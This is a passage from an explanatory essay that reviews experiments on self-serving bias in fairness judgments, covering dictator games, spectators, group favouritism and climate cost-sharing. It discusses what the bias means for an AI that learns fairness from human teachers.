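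So a little over half of the unfairness seems to have been sincere, but this estimate is based on 12 people and assumes that dictators' beliefs about fairness stayed the same between the two divisions. Konow concedes that some dictators may have repeated their first division to look consistent to an experimenter who knew who they were, which would make the bias look larger than it was. The estimate is probably also pushed down by the almost one-quarter of unfair dictators who doubted that their partner existed, since a person can take everything from an imaginary partner without distorting any belief about fairness. Without these doubters, the average rises to 71%.

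Later experiments disagree about the second division. Amasino, Pace and van der Weele (2023), in *Self-serving Bias in Redistribution Choices*, replicated Konow's pattern with 600 dictators, while Halko and Miettinen (2016), in *From ideals to deals*, found no leftover bias in negotiators who later became arbitrators. Konow also observed only people's choices and did not measure discomfort directly. *Do I Really Want to Know?* partly fills this gap. In its experiment, people could stay ignorant of how their choices affected a partner, and their use of this option was related to indirect measures of cognitive dissonance.

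### Choosing among principles

In Konow's model, a belief about fairness is an amount of money, but people usually defend an amount with a principle. In Amasino and colleagues' model, a person gives some weight to each of the egalitarian, meritocratic and libertarian rules, and shifts weight towards whichever pays best. If Dan weights the meritocratic and libertarian rules equally, he will think that $30 of the $60 is fair for him. If he moves to three-quarters libertarian, he will think that $35 is fair. He still gives the meritocratic rule some weight, so he could truthfully say that he cares about how many questions each of them answered.

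When Amasino and colleagues randomly gave dictators a high or low pay rate, the two groups reported different views of what is fair. They also differed in their beliefs about how well people had performed, but not detectably in their beliefs about what others consider fair. Only the difference in their own views of fairness explained a significant part of the gap in how they divided money. Asking teachers for principles instead of verdicts on cases may therefore not protect an AI from bias, because the teachers' stakes may have changed the principles themselves.

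In *Self-interest and fairness*, Rodriguez-Lara and Moreno-Garrido (2011) tested whether dictators follow any one principle when dividing a sum they and their recipients had jointly earned by working at different rates of pay. No single rule explained the divisions. The rule that fitted a dictator's choice depended on whether the dictator's rate was higher or lower than the recipient's, and in each case it tended to be the one that gave the dictator most. In the quiz example, a dictator in Dan's position would look like a libertarian and one in Cleo's like a meritocrat.

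An earlier version of the paper, *Self interest and justice principle*, interprets the principles as a constraint on people who otherwise want as much as they can get. A purely selfish Dan would take all $60, but if he needs a principle to justify his share, he has to stop at $40, because no familiar principle gives him more. The short list of available principles is therefore a second limit on the bias, in addition to the one in Konow's model, where self-deception gets harder the further it goes. If the list is right, the spread between the shares these principles give is roughly the most that bias can shift a sincere verdict.

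Comparing highly paid dictators with poorly paid ones cannot show that any individual would switch principles. In *The Consistency of Fairness Rules*, Ubeda (2010) followed the same 60 Oxford students through 20 rounds. In each round, the students unscrambled words for tokens, and each then had a 50% chance of losing half of them. Everyone then proposed how to divide the joint total with a new partner, and nobody learned what the others had proposed until the experiment was over. Students' earnings and luck varied relative to their partners', so the most profitable principle changed from round to round.

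In the first round, Ubeda found the usual mixture of selfish, egalitarian, meritocratic and libertarian divisions. Over 20 rounds, the selfish students and strict egalitarians kept to their rules, but nobody applied the meritocratic or libertarian rule consistently. The inconsistent students tended to pick whichever rule paid them most at the time, though a single decision by one of them would have looked principled.

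Not every study finds this bias. Ubeda notes that in a 2007 experiment by Cappelen and colleagues, where people invested money and then divided the returns, participants did not lean towards the fairness ideal that favoured them. Whenever real money is divided, someone who takes the libertarian share may also only want an excuse for taking the money.

In *Money or morality*, Luhan, Poulsen and Roos (2019) asked participants, before they had anything to gain, how two hypothetical people should divide money earned through talent, effort and luck. The participants then earned money in these three ways themselves and bargained over it. According to a later summary in *A matter of principle or a matter of money?* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2026), observers generally thought it fair to redistribute money that came from luck and to leave the rewards of work with the worker. Once they had earnings of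 their own, those who had earned a lot favoured no redistribution and those who had earned little favoured equal shares.

Some of this reversal may be strategic overstatement, because the participants were bargaining over the money in the second stage.

Chugunova and Luhan's own experiment avoids this objection, because the fairness ratings affected nobody's pay. The 334 participants, nearly all students, earned one type of token from a coin toss, another from a counting task and a third from a reasoning puzzle. A third party then decided whether to redistribute the tokens within each pair. Participants rated the fairness of the result on a seven-point scale when they knew only that each token was worth between 1 and 6 cents. They rated it again after learning that a coin-toss token was worth 4 cents, a counting token 2 cents and a puzzle token 3 cents.

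Although the division had not changed, high earners now tended to rate it as fairer and low earners as less fair. Among people who had given the same first rating, €4 more in final pay was associated with a second rating about 0.4 points higher. The shift was small, but these people had a stake from the start and already knew how many tokens everyone had. Learning what the tokens were worth in cash still moved their ratings further.

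The token values gave participants some legitimate new information. If one person holds 100 coin-toss tokens and the other holds 100 counting tokens, a division that looked equal turns out to be €4 against €2, and an egalitarian should lower her fairness rating whichever of the two people she is. It is much harder to find a principle by which the same information should lead the winner to raise her rating and the loser to lower hers. Participants also learned at the same moment which of their six pairings would determine their pay, so the experiment cannot entirely separate the effects of the two pieces of information. The 140 people who had received exactly the division they had called fair showed no such upward shift with higher pay.

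### Why ambiguity enlarges the bias

Ambiguity enters Konow's model through *β*, because self-deception is easier when a respectable argument for the larger share is already available. Suppose ambiguity halves the model's cost of self-deception in the $100 example, to (*φ* − 50)²/40. The person then believes that $67.50 is fair, up from $60, and takes $85 instead of $80. If self-deception were impossible, he would believe that $50 is fair and take about $73. So the excuse leads him to take more from the other person, as well as making him feel better about what he would have taken anyway.

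Konow's data partly support the model. An arbitrary pay rate is a poor reason for taking more, but a rate far above the partner's makes a better pretext than one barely above it. In the second division, dictators gave the high-rate stranger about 43 cents more for each extra dollar the rates had credited to the dictators themselves, as the model predicts. But they did not take significantly more for themselves in the first division, and Konow calls the evidence partly inconclusive. He also suggests that differences in ambiguity explain why people are much less generous in some dictator games than in others. In some of the games where people gave least, dictators had won a contest for the role and heard repeatedly that they had earned it. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the fact, and the experiments differed in other ways too.

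Kandul and Nikolaychuk (2023), in *I win it's fair, you win it's not*, used a pretext with no substance. They showed pairs of players a necklace of 19 beads and asked both to guess which bead a computer had picked at random. In one version, the player with the closer guess became the dictator and divided €5. In another, the player with the further guess became the dictator, and a control group got their roles by an ordinary lottery. All three procedures were in fact lotteries, since nobody could be good at guessing. Players decided how much they would give as dictator before learning whether they had the role.

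They offered €1.69 on average in the ordinary lottery and €1.31 when they had made the better guess. A lucky guess was apparently enough to make them feel entitled to more. If they had applied the same reasoning to other people, they would have offered more than usual when the other player had made the better guess, but they offered €1.71, almost the same as in the ordinary lottery.

The 38-cent difference is significant on a one-sided test, which Kandul and Nikolaychuk justify on the grounds that they predicted its direction, but it would narrowly miss the usual threshold on a two-sided test. Consistent with this difference, the players rated the procedure as fairer when the better guess won than when an ordinary lottery decided (5.47 against 4.65 out of 7), although both players had the same chance either way. Since they gave the ratings after choosing their offers, they may have been justifying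 those offers.

Another rating fits less well. When the worse guess won, players tended to say that the chosen person deserved the role slightly less than the other player did, yet they still gave the other player nothing extra. They seem to have recognised a claim against themselves and ignored it, which is selfishness rather than a biased belief.

People can also acknowledge a principle that counts against them. In *The Flexible Fairness* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2013), 67 students in Beijing judged which half of a screen had more dots, then divided a reward with a supposed partner. Students kept more when only they had judged correctly than they gave the partner when only the partner had. Either bias or general selfishness could produce that asymmetry. But students also rated an equal split as less fair when only the partner had been right than when both had been, even though they received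 the same amount in both cases. Having a stake did not stop them from recognising the partner's stronger claim in a case this clear, where only the partner had visibly earned the reward.

### Who shows the bias

Konow's dictators ranged from scrupulously fair to wholly self-deceived, and some of this variation may reflect character. Bediou and Scherer (2014), in *Egocentric Fairness Perception*, used a questionnaire to sort students in Geneva into *individualists*, who mostly chose the options that were best for themselves, and *prosocials*, who also gave weight to other people's outcomes. The students then did sums to earn money for a joint pot and proposed how to divide it. Their partners were simulated, so the experimenters could make each student's contribution about 24% of the pot in some rounds and about 72% in others.

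The partner could reject an offer, and then both got nothing. As a group, the students kept 46% of the pot when they had contributed little and 64% when they had contributed a lot. An earlier experiment by Bediou, Sacharin and colleagues (2012) had similar results. Small contributors divided the money equally, and large contributors made offers between an equal and a proportional split.

Individualists switched between equality and proportionality. The amount they kept was statistically indistinguishable from half when they had contributed little, and from a proportional share when they had contributed a lot. Prosocials compromised between the two principles in both situations, even when strict equality would have paid them better. Bediou and Scherer conclude that the bias in offers appeared only among individualists.

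There were 12 individualists and 18 prosocials, and Bediou and Scherer describe the comparison as exploratory and underpowered. The two groups differed significantly only when they had contributed little. With only 12 individualists, finding no difference between their offers and those a principle prescribes is weak evidence that they were following it. Because partners could reject unfair offers, individualists may have chosen the most profitable division their partners would accept, whether or not they thought it fair.

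The students also rated the fairness of offers they received, and the group as a whole favoured its own interest. They rated equal splits as fairer when they had contributed little and proportional splits as fairer when they had contributed a lot. But they accepted nearly all offers of either kind, so an AI that observed only their acceptances would have missed this bias.

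## Why the bias persists in judges who have nothing to gain

Almost everyone in the experiments described so far either stood to gain from one answer or was playing the part of someone who did. An AI could avoid asking such people. To divide the bonus between the day shift and the night shift, it could ask employees of other companies, who will never receive any of it. This looks promising because the spectators in Konow's letter-stuffing experiment ignored the arbitrary pay rates. But it will be enough only if people set aside their own interests when they judge a case that doesn't involve them.

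### Konow's argument for informed spectators

Adam Smith thought that the best judge of conduct was an *impartial spectator*, someone who knows the relevant facts and has no part in the matter. Rawls's veil of ignorance makes people impartial by withholding information, whereas Smith's spectator should have as much of it as possible. *Is Fairness in the Eye of the Beholder?* (Konow, 2006) makes Smith's idea testable. Nobody is perfectly informed or entirely detached, so Konow studies *quasi-spectators*, who have no obvious stake in a case and know some of the facts. If they share the same basic values and disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about missing facts, their verdicts should converge as they learn more. If they hold different values, or quietly side with one party, more facts could just as well make their verdicts diverge.

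Konow wrote eight short cases and collected verdicts from 1,383 students. For each case, one group read a basic version and another read the same text with extra information. One case concerned a pulp mill polluting a river in a distant part of the country. Both groups read that cutting the pollution would eliminate some of the mill's 400 jobs. The longer version added that a 30% cut would end the smell and eliminate 10 jobs, and that a 60% cut would also make the river safe for swimming and drinking and eliminate 20. Ending the pollution entirely would bring back one type of fish and close the mill. Students who read the basic version recommended an average cut of 42%, compared with 60% among those who read the longer one. The standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary, was about 25 percentage points in the first group and 16 in the second.

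The spread narrowed in all eight cases, and in seven the change was statistically significant. The exception was a case about two people who stuffed envelopes, where even the less informed students had largely agreed. Students who knew that one person had worked 8 of the 11 hours gave him $73.40 of the $100 on average, almost exactly the proportional share of $72.73.

Copying numbers from the extra passage doesn't seem to fully explain why the spread of the students' answers narrowed. In two cases, including the pulp mill, more than half chose a number that the passage suggested, but in the other six only 15% to 31% did. The spread also narrowed in a case about a magazine merger where the extra passage contained no figures.

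Konow also checked whether students' verdicts depended on their personal characteristics. Of 88 possible links between a characteristic and a verdict, 8 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce four or five. Together, the characteristics explained between 3% and 8% of the variation in any one case. In the largest exception, students of communications and fine arts wanted the magazine publisher to end up about $18 billion a year smaller than liberal arts students did. Konow suggests that their training had made them more alert to what a merger with a film studio would do to journalism. They may also have hoped to work for an independent magazine one day. Although they had no stake in this fictional merger, some of them may have had a stake in how such mergers usually turn out.

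Konow (2008), in *The Moral High Ground*, compared spectators with stakeholders in cases of this kind. He found no bias in the spectators' views, and relevant information reduced the stakeholders' bias until it was no longer significant. This seems to conflict with Thompson and Loewenstein's second experiment, in which background information led the union side to name a higher fair salary. The choice of information may explain the difference. Konow counted information as relevant only if it shifted the average spectator's verdict, so it tended to settle the question. Thompson and Loewenstein used material that neutral readers had rated as favouring neither side, which left each side free to pick what suited it.

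Konow's results are a good reason to prefer informed spectators to stakeholders, but agreement among spectators is weaker evidence of impartiality than his argument needs. All his respondents were students at one university. If their backgrounds had biased them in the same direction, extra facts could have moved them toward agreement on a biased answer. Konow accepts that unrepresentative experience can distort even a fully informed spectator's judgment.

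### Stakeholders who later became spectators

The experience that matters here is having had a stake. In *Fair Shares and Selective Attention*, Amasino, Pace and van der Weele (2024) studied its effect on the same 600 dictators whose views of fairness they analysed in their paper on redistribution. The figures here come from their 2021 working paper, which has the same main findings as the published article.

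On the first day, participants did puzzles and simple tasks online. They knew that a random draw would set each person's pay per correct answer at either a low rate or a high rate three times as large. The dictators learned their rate the next day. Each then made 20 decisions about how to split a joint pot, about £7 on average, with someone who had the other rate. They then made 20 more decisions about how to split a pot between two strangers, one with each rate. The researchers carried out one of the 40 decisions. If it was a split between strangers, the dictator received £1 regardless of how the money was divided.

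Before each division, the dictator had six seconds to look at four closed boxes on the screen. Two contained *merit* information (the number of correct answers each person had given), and two contained *outcome* information (the money each person had brought in). A box opened only while the mouse pointer was over it, so the software could record how long each dictator looked at each box.

The meritocratic rule depends on the merit boxes and the libertarian rule on the outcome boxes. High-rate dictators, like Dan in the quiz example, usually had more to gain from the outcome boxes.

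In one experiment, 200 dictators could look at whatever they liked. In a second, the software steered the attention of the other 400. In 14 of every 20 rounds, boxes of one kind could stay open for 1.6 seconds each and boxes of the other kind for only 0.4 seconds. Even 0.4 seconds is long enough to read a number, so everyone could use all the information.

| Role when dividing | Attention | Share that high-rate dictators gave to the high-rate person | Share that low-rate dictators gave to the high-rate person | Gap (percentage points) |
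|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder | Unrestricted | 61.5% | 50.4% | 11.1 |
| Stakeholder | Steered to merit | 59.1% | 48.3% | 10.8 |
| Stakeholder | Steered to outcome | 64.1% | 48.4% | 15.7 |
| Spectator | Unrestricted | 56.3% | 52.0% | 4.3 |
| Spectator | Steered to merit | 54.4% | 52.5% | 1.9 |
| Spectator | Steered to outcome | 56.5% | 52.1% | 4.4 |

With attention unrestricted, the gap between the two kinds of dictator shrank by about three-fifths, from 11.1 points to 4.3, when they divided other people's money instead of their own. Greed can't explain the remaining gap, because these dictators had nothing to gain. Different knowledge of the tasks can't explain it either, because a random draw had decided who got which rate.

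As spectators, the high-rate dictators were also 10 percentage points more likely than the low-rate ones to follow the libertarian rule, and about 6 points less likely to divide the money equally. This matches what Amasino and colleagues found when they asked these dictators directly what is fair.

### What the dictators looked at

The dictators' rates also affected what they looked at. As stakeholders with unrestricted attention, those with the high rate looked at the money each person had brought in for 0.44 seconds longer than at the number of correct answers, compared with only 0.09 seconds longer for those with the low rate. The difference grew over the 20 rounds, as if people were learning which boxes they preferred. Both groups looked relatively longer at correct answers once they had become spectators. The difference between the groups was still about 0.44 seconds, but the evidence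 for it was less certain.

Steering attention changed how stakeholders divided the money. Dictators of both kinds, taken together, gave the high-rate person 56.3% when steered to outcome information and 53.6% when steered to merit information. Nearly all of this difference came from the high-rate dictators. Amasino and colleagues estimate that moving half a second of attention from outcome to merit cuts the effect of a dictator's rate by about 40%, though the estimate is imprecise.

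That estimate comes from comparing people steered to look at merit with people steered to look at outcomes. The gap was 10.8 points among those steered to merit, almost the same as the 11.1 points among dictators who could look where they liked. The two experiments took place four months apart, so this second comparison is rough, but it suggests that attention to money increased the bias more than attention to merit reduced it.

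Steering had no clear effect on spectators. Those steered to merit gave the high-rate person 53.5% on average, and those steered to outcome gave 54.2%. The data are too noisy to show that the 1.9-point gap in the table is really smaller than 4.4 points.

Selective attention also explains very little of the bias. Amasino and colleagues calculate that only 3% to 4% of the effect of a dictator's rate came through the time spent on each kind of box, because the rate changed people's attention only slightly. An AI that watched what its teachers read would therefore miss most of the bias.

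The gap may also have persisted for other reasons. The dictators always acted as stakeholders first, so some may have carried on out of habit, or favoured the high-rate stranger to justify what they had just taken for themselves. They may also have felt loyal to people in the same position as themselves. Amasino and colleagues note that in a similar experiment, reported in *How economic success shapes redistribution* (Dorin, Hainguerlot and colleagues, 2021), both loyalty to one's own group and changed views of fairness contributed to the bias. To separate changed principles from these motives, an experiment needs judges who have taken nothing and have no more in common with one party than with the other.

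### Neuber's circle

Neuber (2021) met both conditions in *Egocentric Norm Adoption*. He placed 372 people, mostly students, in pairs and arranged the pairs in a circle. The first pair decided for the second, the second for the third, and so on until the last pair decided for the first. Everyone's earnings depended on decisions like the ones they were making, but nobody could affect their own earnings or those of the people deciding for them.

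Each person made two decisions about the next pair, each time choosing one of 20 ways to divide points, worth one cent each, between the two players. In the first decision, equality conflicted with efficiency. The most equal division gave both players 200 points, and the most efficient gave one player 990 and the other 10. In the second, equality conflicted with equity. One player had earned 1,000 points for the pair by guessing well how many dots were in a picture, and the divisions ranged from 500 points each to 975 for the earner and 25 for the partner.

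Neuber also randomly assigned everyone a position in each decision. People knew their own positions before deciding for anyone else, so they knew which principle would earn them money if the pair before them applied it.

People's own positions influenced what they chose for others. In the second decision, those who were earners in their own pair gave the earner they were judging 656 points on average, while those who were partners gave 578, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. At least half of the partners chose an exactly even split. In the first decision, people who stood to gain from efficiency left the less fortunate player with 112 points on average, while those who stood to gain from equality left that player with 138, a difference of 0.37 standard deviations. Neuber still found the bias after leaving out everyone with a very large lean in either direction, so it was not due to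 a few extreme cases.

To rule out favouritism towards similar people, Neuber crossed the positions. Suppose Eva decides for Finn and Gus.

| | Gains in the first decision from | Gains in the second decision from |
|---|---|---|
| Eva | Efficiency | Equality |
| Finn | Efficiency | Equity |
| Gus | Equality | Equality |

Eva has one position in common with each man. If she wants to help whoever is more like her, she has no reason to prefer either. If one of the positions matters more to her identity, she should favour the same man both times. But if she has adopted the principles that suit her, she should favour Finn in the first decision and Gus in the second. On average, people in the experiment followed this last pattern.

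People also showed ordinary favouritism. The instructions called one member of each pair Player X and the other Player Y, and people were somewhat more generous to the player who shared their letter. This can't explain the main result, because the letters were unrelated to the positions.

A person's position in one decision also seemed to influence their choice in the other. People who would gain from efficiency in the first decision chose somewhat less equal divisions in the second, where efficiency was not at issue, and the reverse was also true. This evidence is weaker, but it fits the idea that a person's position changes how much they value equality in general. Collecting a teacher's verdicts on a topic where she has no stake may therefore not be enough to avoid the bias, if the same principle affects her interests elsewhere.

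### Mistaking an interest for a principle

Neuber explains the bias as a mistake people make about their own reactions. When someone considers a division, her immediate reaction depends partly on her principles and partly on what such a division would mean for her. She can feel which option appeals to her, but can't tell exactly why. If she underestimates how much of the appeal comes from her own interest, she will credit too much of it to principle.

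A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Two people each have a real concern for efficiency worth 6 units. The first would gain from an efficient division, which adds 4 units to its appeal, so she feels a pull of 10. She recognises only 1 of those 4 units as self-interest and concludes that she values efficiency at 9. The second would lose from the same division, which takes 4 units off its appeal, so she feels a pull of 2. She also recognises only 1 of the 4 units as self-interest, adds it back, and concludes that she values efficiency at 3. When they later judge a case between strangers, both try to set their own interests aside, but the first gives efficiency a weight of 9 and the second gives it a weight of 3.

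If this account is right, people should be largely unaware of the bias. Neuber tested this by asking about other people's choices. After deciding, participants guessed the average decision that others in their session had made for comparable pairs, and could earn up to €5 for an accurate guess. Those others held the various positions in equal numbers, so someone who knew her position had swayed her should have expected their average to lean less in her favour. But the guesses leaned towards the guesser's own position by 0.32 standard deviations in the first decision and 0.42 in the second, almost as much as the decisions had. When Neuber adjusted for these guesses, the effect of a person's position on her decisions fell by more than half. He concludes that most, and perhaps all, of the bias is unconscious.

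The guesses support this conclusion but don't prove it. People tend to assume that others agree with them, so someone who had made a choice for any reason might have guessed that it was typical. The guesses may also reflect wishful thinking, since participants stood to gain if others applied the favourable principle. Neuber also raises the possibility that people chose as they hoped others would choose, as if their own decision could bring this about. He suggests repeating the experiment with a computer deciding some people's earnings. If those people had only been hoping to influence others, their bias should then shrink.

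Amasino and colleagues' dictators expected other people's ratings of the fairness principles to depend on those people's rates of pay. This may not mean they were more self-aware than Neuber's participants. They had to make separate predictions for people with high and low rates, which draws attention to the difference, whereas Neuber asked for a single average. People may well know that interests influence other people's ideas of fairness and still fail to notice the influence on their own.

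The bias was weaker among people who said they usually try to see things from others' point of view. It had almost no relation to how altruistic people said they were. These correlations with questionnaire answers may not reflect causes, but they fit Neuber's explanation, since a generous person can give up her own money and still misjudge which principle is right.

### A person's history as a source of bias

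An AI could screen out conflicts of interest, as people usually do with judges and advisers, by asking each teacher whether the decision will affect her pay. But this would miss teachers who have a stake only in the principle. A night nurse at a distant hospital could truthfully say that the factory's bonus won't affect her pay, yet she would benefit if employers in general came to believe that night work deserves more. Neuber's participants were in much the same situation, since they had nothing to gain from the case before them but could benefit from the principle. If the AI derives a general rule from its cases and applies it widely, almost every teacher will have a stake of this kind.

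A past stake can matter too, as it did for the dictators who kept favouring the high rate. Studies outside the laboratory suggest that such effects can long outlast an experiment. Neuber cites an analysis of American survey data by Alberto Alesina and Paola Giuliano, which found that adults from richer families support less redistribution than others with the same current income. Parents pass on many things besides money, so this is not clear evidence of bias. Amasino and colleagues cite two studies that come closer to an experiment. In one, people who acquired legal title to their land by chance became more favourable to markets. In the other, becoming ill or disabled made equality more appealing to people.

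People's position in society may also affect what they want to know. In a survey of 767 people, Amasino and colleagues offered a choice between an article about the role of luck in success and one about why high earners work longer hours. Among people with incomes below £10,000, 56.4% chose the article about luck, compared with 35.7% of those with incomes above £70,000. Nobody's income depended on the choice. But after years of such choices, a spectator may know a lot about the subject, but mostly about one side of it.

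An AI would therefore need to know more than whether a teacher stands to gain from the case. It could ask which positions she has held and whether she would benefit if everyone followed the principle behind her verdict. The answers would be harder to interpret than the results of these experiments, because a nurse who has worked night shifts for years has learned what the work does to people's sleep and family life, while the dictators learned nothing from their high rate about what anyone deserved. Smith's impartial spectator is supposed to draw on such experience, and the nurse may have acquired it together with her bias.

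## How group membership shapes judgments of fairness

Other night workers have learned much of what the night nurse knows about night work. If an AI asked a hundred night workers and a hundred day workers how to divide the factory's bonus, the two groups would probably disagree, for any of three reasons. The night workers would get more money if the AI followed their verdicts, so they share an interest. They may also want their own group to do well, which psychologists call *in-group favouritism*. And they know from experience what night work does to people. Interest and favouritism both produce group-interested bias, but experience may be a good reason for a verdict.

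### How to separate the three causes

All three causes shift the night workers' verdicts in the same direction, so researchers can't identify the cause from a survey that only finds a gap between the groups. They have to remove the causes one at a time.

| Design | What could explain a remaining gap |
|---|---|
| People judge their own group's case | Interest, favouritism or experience |
| People with no stake judge a case between members of the two groups | Favouritism or experience |
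| People judge the same case with the groups disguised | Experience |
| A lottery gives some members of each group a stake (the gap is between those with and without it) | Interest |

Both shifts could, for example, divide a bonus at a company where none of them works. This removes their direct stake but not their interest in a principle. Neuber found such an interest in his participants and needed crossed roles to separate it from favouritism. The researcher could then replace night work with another hardship, so that nobody recognises their own group. If the night workers still gave more than the day workers did to the team with the hardship, the two groups would seem to hold different principles. But the disguise also stops people from using what they know about night work. If the gap disappears, either bias or that knowledge could have caused it.

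Researchers often trace work on group loyalty to Hastorf and Cantril's 1954 football study, in which students from two universities watched the same film of a game and counted different numbers of fouls. Because they all saw the same film and had no money riding on the count, loyalty to their university is the most likely explanation for the difference, though they may have heard different accounts of the game beforehand.

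### American and Chinese students on the costs of climate policy

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to countries, so Kriss, Loewenstein and colleagues (2011) disguised the case instead in *Behind the veil of ignorance*. They recruited 332 American citizens at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and 292 Chinese citizens at Renmin University in Beijing, and randomly gave each student one of three versions of a problem.

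In the open version, the United States and China had to cut greenhouse gas emissions, at a cost of 1% of their joint GDP. In a disguised version, "Country A" and "Country B" had to build a dam on a shared river to prevent floods. In a second disguised version, two neighbouring farmers had to divert a stream. The economics were the same in all three versions, with one party richer but growing slowly and the other poorer but growing fast. Students saw graphs of each party's future income and moved a slider until the division of the cost seemed fairest to them. They didn't know that students in another country were taking part or that other versions existed.

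| Version | Share of cost that American students gave China or its counterpart | Share that Chinese students gave it |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 41.7% | 26.3% |
| Country A and Country B | 33.9% | 33.6% |
| Two farmers | 37.9% | 34.8% |

In the open version, which named the countries, each group favoured its own. According to the graphs, the difference between the two groups' averages was worth about $12,000 a year to each American by 2040. The groups did not differ significantly in the disguised versions. In the version about Country A and Country B, the sample is too small to rule out a gap of a few points, but a gap of 15 points would have been obvious. Compared with that version, naming the countries moved the Americans' average by about 8 points and the Chinese average by about 7, each in favour of their own country.

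Kriss and colleagues also calculated how often a randomly paired American and Chinese student could agree, meaning that the American asked China to pay no more than the Chinese student considered fair. If both groups held identical views, half of the pairs could agree. Their figures imply that about 27% could agree when the countries were named and nearly 48% when they were not.

They conclude that the disagreement did not come from cultural differences in what people consider fair. This seems right for general principles, since the two groups divided the cost of the dam almost identically. But the dam version changed the problem as well as the names, and it left out things people know about climate change. A Chinese student may have thought that rich countries had caused most of the warming so far, and an American student may have thought that China now emitted more than any other country.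 Both facts are relevant to who should pay, so some of the 15-point gap could reflect them. Even so, each group would have had to think mainly of the facts that helped its own country, which is how the bias seems to work in the motorcycle accident case too. A version about a dam between the United States and China would have shown how much the names mattered on their own.

The 31 Carnegie Mellon students who saw the open version and were not American citizens provide a rough check. On average they gave China 33.2% of the cost, close to the answers to the disguised version and significantly less than the American citizens gave it. They lived in the same city as the citizens and presumably read much the same news, so local information doesn't easily explain the citizens' higher figure. However, there were few of them, and some may have been Chinese.

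The experiment doesn't separate material interest from favouritism, because naming the countries brings in both. Differences among Americans' answers suggest that favouritism played a part. Those who called themselves very patriotic assigned China about 13 points more of the cost than other Americans, and Democrats assigned it about 10 points less than non-Democrats. Material interest doesn't easily explain these differences, because a patriotic American would pay no more for climate policy than an unpatriotic one. But patriotism may go together with other beliefs about China or the climate.

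The Chinese students' answers also depended on where the slider started. When it started at the end where China paid nothing, they assigned China about 9 points less of the cost than when it started at the other end. This happened only in the open version, and the Americans showed no such effect. Kriss and colleagues suggest that the starting point influenced people when it gave them an answer they wanted. An AI that asked for verdicts with a slider could therefore increase the bias just by where it set the starting point.

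### Which rules countries support in climate negotiations

Real climate negotiators have more than two parties to satisfy and several respectable rules to choose from. Lange, Löschel and colleagues (2009), in *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations*, studied four of them:

- *equal emissions per person*, so that a country with 10% of the world's people may produce 10% of its emissions;
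- *equal percentage cuts* from current emissions;
- *polluter pays*, with costs in proportion to emissions;
- *ability to pay*, with costs in proportion to GDP.

They used an energy model to project what each rule would cost four parties in 2020. In 2004, they also sent a questionnaire to about 1,500 people involved in climate policy and received 230 replies. Respondents said how strongly they expected each party to support each rule. The percentages below are the shares of respondents who expected high or very high support.

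| Party | Rules, from cheapest to most expensive | Rules, from most to least expected support |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Polluter pays, ability to pay, equal cuts, equal per person | Polluter pays (78%), ability to pay (56%), equal cuts (51%), equal per person (40%) |
| Russia | Equal cuts, ability to pay, polluter pays, equal per person | Equal cuts (54%), ability to pay (53%), polluter pays (43%), equal per person (31%) |
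| United States | Ability to pay, polluter pays, equal cuts, equal per person | Equal cuts (61%), polluter pays (41%), equal per person (36%), ability to pay (30%) |
| Developing countries, including China | Equal per person, equal cuts, then the other two | Ability to pay (66%), polluter pays (61%), equal per person (60%), equal cuts (29%) |

For the European Union and Russia, the order of support for the rules exactly matches the order of their costs. For the United States, the cheapest rule was ability to pay, which respondents thought it supported least. Lange and colleagues explain that this rule looks cheap for the United States only because they expected developing economies to grow quickly by 2020. At the time of the survey, it would have cost the United States much more. Developing countries' support for the polluter-pays rule fits their self-interest if the rule counts emissions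 since 1860 and not just current ones. These explanations are plausible, but researchers who can choose the date and the definition after seeing the answers can make almost any position look self-interested.

The survey also measured what other people thought the parties supported, not what anyone in those parties considered fair. Only about 4% of respondents lived in the United States and 1% in Russia. Respondents who assumed countries follow their interests might have guessed the positions from the costs. That would produce a match whether or not the assumption was true. Kriss and colleagues add that the study can't rule out real differences between cultures in what people consider fair.

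Lange and colleagues assume that parties choose their arguments deliberately, as a tactic, although they accept that unconscious bias would produce the same pattern. Respondents from outside a group were more likely than its members to see self-interest in its position. *On the Self-serving Use of Equity Principles in International Climate Negotiations*, an earlier version of the study, reports that 97% of respondents from the European Union thought material self-interest played an important role in the developing countries' position, compared with 75% of respondents from developing countries. For the European Union's position, 71% of respondents from developing countries saw self-interest at work, compared with 52% of respondents from the European Union.

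At least one side must have misjudged each position. Insiders may know their own motives better or may flatter themselves, and outsiders may be too cynical. An AI could not tell who is right by asking each group how biased the other is.

Even in this survey, self-interest did not explain everything. A little over half of the respondents expected the European Union to support exempting poor countries from emission cuts, compared with about a third for the United States and Russia. Yet the exemption would have raised the European Union's costs too, though by less than those of the United States and Russia.

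### Favouritism without a stake

An experiment can completely remove people's financial interest in a decision by having them divide money they will never receive. In *Redistribution beyond equality and status quo*, Fischbacher, Grammling and Hausfeld had 60 participants in Constance, Germany, each make 63 decisions about how to divide points among five other people. A participant whose decisions counted received €20 whatever she chose.

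Before each decision, the participant saw an initial division and one fact about each recipient: whether they were German, whether they were politically left or right, or whether their seat number was odd or even. She could then change the division in steps, from −10 to 20. Zero left it as it was, and 10 made everyone equal. Above 10 the ranking reversed, and at 20 the poorest recipient got everything. Negative steps increased the inequality, and at −10 the richest recipient got everything.

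| What participants knew about recipients | Average steps when own group started poor | Average steps when own group started rich |
|---|---|---|
| Political side | 13.0 | −0.3 |
| Nationality | 10.4 | 4.6 |
| Odd or even seat number | 10.3 | 4.2 |

Participants went past equality when this helped their own group and stopped well short of it when it didn't. If they had cared only about how equal the division was, the two columns would be the same. In 43% of decisions, they made the initial inequality worse or reversed the ranking, and 92% of those decisions favoured their own group. Politics had about twice the effect of nationality, which had no more effect than seat number.

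Participants did pay some attention to fairness. They redistributed about one step less when recipients had earned their points through effort than when they had received them by luck. This difference was small compared with the 6 to 13 steps that depended on whose side was poor. When the people with the most expensive phones had received the most points, which is hard to defend on any principle, participants redistributed no more than they did after a lottery.

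The averages again hide large differences between people. Fischbacher and colleagues sorted the 60 participants into five types. The largest type, with 22 participants, mostly made everyone equal. Another favoured its own side whichever grouping was shown. A third ignored nationality but treated political opponents harshly. Neither participants' politics nor their answers to a questionnaire about moral values predicted how much they redistributed, although only nine participants were on the right.

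However, nobody asked the participants what they thought was fair. Some may have known that a seat number is a poor reason to give someone more money and used it anyway. Seeing the groups on the screen 63 times may also have suggested to participants that the groups were supposed to matter. The experiment shows how strongly loyalty can affect what people choose for others, but not how far it changes what they believe is fair.

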